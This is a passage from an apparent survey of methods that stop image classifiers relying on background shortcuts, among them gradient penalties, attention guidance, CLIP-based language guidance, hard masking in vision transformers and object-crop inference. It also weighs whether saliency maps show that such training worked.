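Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging them on relevant ones. Even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when the network is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

They found that log-probabilities worked best. With two classes and a probability p for one of them, the gradient inside the penalty is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of f. For the two waterbirds above, the background's gradients then have magnitudes of 2.8 and 2.5 instead of 0.09 and 0.21. The penalty therefore still acts on images that the network classifies confidently.

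The main test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the square's shade showed which digit it was, and in testing it was random. A network trained in the standard way reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set but 55% on the test set. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as a network trained without the squares.

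Another experiment, closer to the question of simplicity, used tiny coloured images in which either of two rules predicted the label: the four corner pixels matched, or three pixels in the top row all differed. With standard training, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising its reliance on the corners made it learn the other rule, but it then needed more data to become accurate. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn because three different colours can be arranged in 24 ways, while four matching corners can appear in only four colours.

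A developer who suspects a shortcut cannot easily tune λ₁ on held-out images, because these usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend making the penalty about as large as the cross-entropy. If nobody knows what to mark, they train a series of networks, penalising each one where its predecessors had large gradients. With the digits, one repetition restored normal accuracy. Later networks began to use the grey squares again, however, and the procedure does not identify which network is right.

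### Guidance from outlines, attributes and words

Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, applied the penalty to a Grad-CAM map instead of the input gradient. Their method, Guided Attention Inference, minimises

classification loss + α·L_am + ω·L_e.

To calculate L_am, the method removes the region that the map highlights and measures how strongly the network still predicts the correct class. Reducing this score trains the network to produce maps that cover everything that supports that class. L_e is the squared difference between the map and a hand-drawn outline, for the few images that have one. The team set α to 1 and ω to 10.

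Researchers trained networks on ordinary photographs in which boats usually appeared on water. They then collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats, and tested whether each network detected a boat.

| Training | Boats without water | Water without boats | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 30% | 36% |
| With L_am, no outlines | 48% | 62% | 55% |
| With L_am and outlines of 9 boats | 64% | 68% | 66% |
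| With L_am and outlines of 78 boats | 84% | 84% | 84% |

This is good evidence that the network changed what it relies on, because the test measures its answers and not its maps. The test set is small, but the improvement is too large to come from chance on a few images. L_am alone mostly reduced false detections on empty water. That makes sense if the network had learned to require both boat and water, as Li and colleagues suggest. L_am also resembles the counterfactual images of Chang and colleagues.

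Outlines take time to draw, so *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with clicks on the regions that a network should use or avoid. Its system also selects the most informative images to show the user.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Where is the Model Looking At?*, used descriptions of the classes to train a network that predicts a bird's species and attributes such as its belly colour and wing shape, using the same layers for both tasks. They argue that scenery cannot help to predict a specific attribute. This is only partly right, because every image of a species had the same attribute labels, so a background that indicates the species also gives some information about its attributes.

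To measure the effect, they divided a Grad-CAM map's average value on the bird by its average value elsewhere, a ratio similar to the foreground focus of Nauen and colleagues. For ResNet-50, the ratio rose from 3.70 to 6.04, while accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Across the five networks tested, the ratio rose by similar proportions, but accuracy gains ranged from 0.35 to 2.72 points. However, the test photographs showed birds in their usual habitats, so a network could have come to rely less on scenery without becoming much more accurate.

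Words can also replace the outlines. For Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, the source of guidance was CLIP. They applied Grad-CAM to its match between each training image and a phrase such as "a photo of a bird", which gave a map A with values from 0 to 1. The classifier then trains with the added penalty

(λ/m)·Σ |∂y/∂x · (1 − A)|,

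where m is the number of images in the batch. This is close to the penalty of Ross and colleagues, but a pixel can be partly relevant. CLIP only has to find the bird, while the classifier learns to distinguish the two kinds.

On the full Waterbirds dataset, worst-group accuracy with guidance was 2.9 points higher than with the next best method, which gave more weight to the rarer class. Without the exceptional images, the lead over the next best method was 15.2 points. Petryk and colleagues then changed the phrases to ones such as "a photo of a landscape" and made the background the correct answer in validation and testing. The training images and labels stayed the same, but guidance now raised worst-group accuracy on backgrounds from 72.9% to 80.2%. Guidance can therefore supply information about the task that the labels lack.

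The guidance also helped on photographs without pasted objects. Accuracy in classifying five kinds of red meat rose from 67.4% to 71.2%. In photographs of people, the share of women labelled correctly rose from 66.8% to 74.2%, but the share of men fell from 83.6% to 79.8%. Petryk and colleagues note that the method fails when CLIP cannot locate the relevant object and cannot help when the misleading feature occupies the same pixels as the core feature.

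### Object-Focused Background Debiasing

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OFBD*, present a method that applies similar ideas to long-tailed datasets, in which some classes have many images and others very few. They argue that rare classes suffer most from background shortcuts because their few photographs tend to share a setting. If every fox in the training set is in snow, for example, the network can use the snow to predict the label.

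Object-Focused Background Debiasing has two parts, one of which does change the backgrounds. This part, FG-CutMix, works as follows:

1. A program proposes random rectangles in a photograph, and a small selector network chooses several of them.
2. The program keeps each chosen rectangle and replaces the rest of the picture with another photograph.
3. The selector receives a reward of 1 if the classifier finds the original class more likely than the other photograph's class, and 0 otherwise.
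4. The classifier trains on the mixed images, with labels adjusted for the mixture.

The other part, Background-guided Feature Rectification, leaves the images unchanged. It gives each position u in the network's final grid a background score B_u between 0 and 1. The score is low where the activity differs strongly from the average over the image, on the assumption that objects stand out. The classifier then receives

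average over positions of (1 − λ·B_u)·F_u,

where F_u is the activity at u and λ is 0.5. The average score was 0.37 on objects and 0.63 on backgrounds, which gives weights of about 0.82 and 0.68. A typical background position therefore counts only about 16% less than a typical object position.

Chen and colleagues added both parts to existing methods for long-tailed data. The table shows overall accuracy. BCL learns partly by comparing images, and MKP was the strongest baseline.

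| Dataset | Baseline | Without OFBD | With OFBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | Standard training | 38.3% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | BCL | 51.8% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | MKP | 53.2% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet, long-tailed | Standard training | 44.8% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet, long-tailed | MKP | 57.9% | 58.5% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Standard training | 66.0% | 69.8% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | MKP | 74.4% | 74.6% |

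Most of the benefit went to rare classes. With standard training on CIFAR-100, accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images rose from 9.1% to 23.9%. With BCL and an imbalance four times as severe, accuracy rose by 3.7 points on rare classes but fell by the same amount on common ones.

These gains could come from more varied training images as well as from less reliance on backgrounds. With BCL on CIFAR-100, FG-CutMix alone added 1.5 points and rectification alone added 1.1. A better test of reliance on backgrounds used altered images from the long-tailed ImageNet. Accuracy with BCL rose from 31.2% to 38.2% on objects with swapped backgrounds and from 40.2% to 42.0% on objects alone, while accuracy on backgrounds alone fell from 20.2% to 18.9%. The gain on swapped backgrounds suggests that the network relied more on the object. But FG-CutMix had trained it on composite pictures, so familiarity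 with them may account for part of that gain.

### Crops that follow gaze

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, and they usually look at objects. In *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning* (2025), Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues imitated this with about 3,600 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Only 45 hours had recorded eye movements, so they used a gaze-prediction model to estimate where the wearer was looking in the rest.

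The researchers cropped a square around the gaze point in each frame and trained a ResNet-50 on the crops without labels. The network learned to give similar outputs for crops from nearby moments and different outputs for crops from unrelated frames. The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs for each of several labelled datasets.

Training on crops instead of the full view raised ImageNet accuracy from 49.0% to 50.6%. The gain was larger for fine distinctions, such as pet breeds (34.9% to 47.6%). Average accuracy on two easy ten-class tasks fell from 75.6% to 75.1%. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suspect that the background is often enough to solve such tasks.

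Frames were 540 pixels square, and crops of 224 or 336 pixels worked best for recognising objects. Crops of 112 pixels, about 4% of the frame, worked worst. On ImageNet-9, removing the background hurt the network trained on 336-pixel crops relatively less than the one trained on full frames, and removing the object hurt it relatively more, so it relied more on the object. The trend reversed with 112-pixel crops, which often cut off most of the object and leave the network less to learn from.

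Gaze itself contributed little. Always cropping the centre of the frame gave an average accuracy within one point of that from gaze-based cropping on every kind of task except recognising individual objects, where gaze raised accuracy from 62.8% to 67.0%, mostly because of one dataset. People tend to turn their heads towards what they are looking at, so a central crop contains much of the same information.

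### Masking the background in a transformer

Because a crop is rectangular, it usually includes some background. A mask that follows the object's outline could exclude the background, but its timing matters. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* that many methods apply an attention map only after the network has mixed information from the whole image. The maps are also usually soft, so background positions keep a small weight.

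The iFAM method uses two vision transformers. The first receives the whole image and assigns each patch to the background or to one of several object parts. It learns these parts from class labels and general assumptions about what parts look like, without being given their outlines. The second receives only the patches assigned to parts and predicts the label.

The mask acts inside every attention layer of the second transformer. Such a layer calculates a matching score for each pair of patches and converts the scores into weights with

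softmax(QKᵀ/√D + M).

QKᵀ/√D contains the matching scores. M is 0 when both patches belong to the object and −∞ when either is background. Softmax turns −∞ into a weight of exactly zero, so no information can pass from a background patch to an object patch. During training, the network calculates its answer with a mask that is strictly on or off, but the method uses the mask's underlying soft values to calculate gradients for the first transformer.

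Early masking made a large difference on Waterbirds. With correct outlines supplied by hand, worst-group accuracy was 97.2% when the mask was applied before the classifier and 84.0% when it was applied after the features were computed. iFAM, which locates the birds without supplied outlines, reached 97.0%. But fine-tuning DINOv2 without a mask gave 95.8%, so with strong pretraining, a mask adds little on this dataset.

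ImageNet-9 gives clearer evidence. Moving an object from a background of its own class to a random one lowered DINOv2's accuracy by 6.0 points, from 93.1% to 87.1%, and iFAM's by 2.4 points, from 93.5% to 91.1%. iFAM's greater robustness came with a small loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs, where it scored 97.5% and DINOv2 scored 98.1%.

Aniraj and colleagues say masking guarantees that the classifier cannot use the background. This holds for the contents of the masked patches, but the first transformer still receives the whole image, so the background can affect which patches it keeps. The pattern of kept patches could also carry information about the class, a problem the researchers acknowledge in earlier methods of this kind.

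After training, a user can exclude a part from all images if it consistently covers a misleading object. The method can also discard patches that are unusually far from what a part looked like in training, which helps when an unfamiliar background object resembles that part.

### Combining the object with the whole image

Discarding the background also discards useful context, so RCOR, the method of Janouskova and colleagues, keeps two predictions and selects one. It operates mainly at inference time, when a trained classifier receives new images. The classifier needs no further training, although fine-tuning it on cropped objects can help.

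A detector first draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a score w for how much it looks like an object of any kind. The classifier then labels each cropped box and the whole image. Let p_k be its confidence in its answer for box k, p_F its confidence for the whole image, and w₁ the highest box score. RCOR selects the box with the largest w_k·p_k, and uses that box's answer if

w_k·p_k > w₁·p_F.

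Otherwise, it uses the answer for the whole image.

Suppose a photograph shows a cheetah in snow beside a rock. The detector gives the animal a score of 0.8 and the rock 0.5. The classifier labels the animal crop "cheetah" with confidence 0.70 and the rock crop "boulder" with confidence 0.60. Multiplying each score by its confidence gives 0.56 for the animal and 0.30 for the rock, so RCOR selects the animal. The classifier labels the whole image "snow leopard" with confidence 0.60, which gives 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48. Since 0.56 is larger, the final label is "cheetah".

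When the selected box has the highest score, as here, w₁ appears on both sides, so the rule takes the more confident answer. If fog reduced the classifier's confidence in "cheetah" to 0.55, RCOR would answer "snow leopard". The rule therefore works only if the classifier is less confident when the background misleads it than when it sees the object clearly.

The table shows accuracy for a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, without fine-tuning on crops. The centre crop is a simple control that cuts off the edges of the picture. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places.

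| Images | Whole image | Centre crop | Object only | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Animals, common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Animals, rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |

RCOR did at least as well as using the whole image on all six sets. The centre crop produced much of the same improvement on rare backgrounds and ObjectNet, so the gain there may come mostly from enlarging the object rather than locating it. ImageNet-A is the exception, where finding the object clearly mattered. On Hard ImageNet, where context is especially informative, the main problem was that the detector often failed to find the right object.

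On Spawrious, the generated pictures of dogs, comparing confidences did worse than using crops alone. A ConvNeXt trained on whole images was right 37.9% of the time, and one trained on crops 94.3%. Combining them gave 83.0%, because the whole-image network was sometimes confidently wrong. On fungi, where surroundings help to identify the species, crops alone lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 45.0%, while the combination raised it to 48.2%.

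### The objection from saliency maps

Many papers present saliency maps that shift from the background to the object as evidence that training worked. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues began with the same assumption but found evidence against it in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). They used several methods to train networks to ignore everything outside a region outlined by an expert, then compared the change in accuracy with the change in the maps.

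In the simplest task, a network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. The position of a small box in a bottom corner also gave the answer during training, but the positions were reversed in the test images. A network trained in the standard way learned to use the box and ranked the test images in exactly the wrong order. The researchers trained another network on images where they had shuffled every pixel outside the crosses, destroying the box. This network did well on unshuffled test images, but its saliency map still highlighted the box.

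For example, suppose a network adds 0.5 to its score for a box in the left corner and 0.5 for one in the right, and every image contains exactly one box, in one of those corners. Integrated gradients correctly attribute 0.5 of the score to the box, but moving it to the other corner never changes the answer.

The reverse error is also possible, where a network relies on the background but its input gradient there is zero. Suppose a network adds 3 to its score for water and subtracts 3 for land, and small changes to either scene don't alter this contribution. The input gradient on the background is then zero for every training image, so a penalty like that of Ross and colleagues is also zero, even though swapping the water for land would change the score by 6.

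Viviano and colleagues also used medical images in which a disease was correlated with the hospital or with the angle of the scan. Training with outlines improved accuracy when the correlation changed, but networks whose maps matched the outlines better did not reliably generalise better. The researchers suggest that poor generalisation may not always be caused by something in a particular part of the image. For example, a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter alters the organ as much as its surroundings.

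One reply is that the objection concerns only the maps, since the methods did improve accuracy under changed conditions, even if they did not do so by correcting the maps. Another is that maps may be more informative when the shortcut has a clear location. In the task with crosses, Viviano and colleagues themselves found a strong relationship between map quality and accuracy, despite the network trained on shuffled pixels. On Waterbirds, the guidance of Petryk and colleagues improved both worst-group accuracy and the share of maps that peaked on the bird.

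These replies support using a map to suggest where a shortcut might be, but not to prove that training removed it. Moayeri and colleagues found similar overlap between maps and objects in networks that responded very differently to noise. Xu and colleagues likewise found that large, similar changes in the maps accompanied very different changes in accuracy.

Hard masking gives a stronger guarantee because the mask controls which patches the classifier receives, rather than estimating which ones it uses. The contents of a removed patch can affect the answer only through the choice of mask. However, the mask does not show which of the remaining pixels affect the answer, and a misleading feature on the object would still reach the classifier.

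### Tests that would show a change in reliance

To show that a network has come to rely more on the object, researchers need to change the image and measure how the network's answers change. The clearest test uses ImageNet-9 to compare accuracy on images whose backgrounds come from the object's own class with accuracy on images with random backgrounds. The gap should shrink after training, as it did for iFAM.

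Researchers should also replace the object and keep the background. A network that uses the object should change its answer when a landbird replaces a waterbird on the same lake. The photographs of water without boats are a simple version of this test, and they revealed false detections that were not apparent from ordinary accuracy. Unedited photographs of animals in common and rare settings also help, although those in rare settings may be harder to classify for reasons other than the setting.

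The right control depends on the method. For cropping, it is a centre crop of similar size. For masking, the background must be replaced before the network chooses its mask, since otherwise the test misses any effect of the background on that choice. A method that uses outlines should be compared with training directly on images whose backgrounds have been scrambled using the same outlines. In the task with crosses, this simple procedure generalised well, while the penalties on input gradients made training unstable and never reached the best accuracy.

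None of these tests shows whether guidance taught the network new features. To find out, researchers could retrain the last layers of a standard network and a guided one on the same balanced images, much as Izmailov and colleagues did for other methods.
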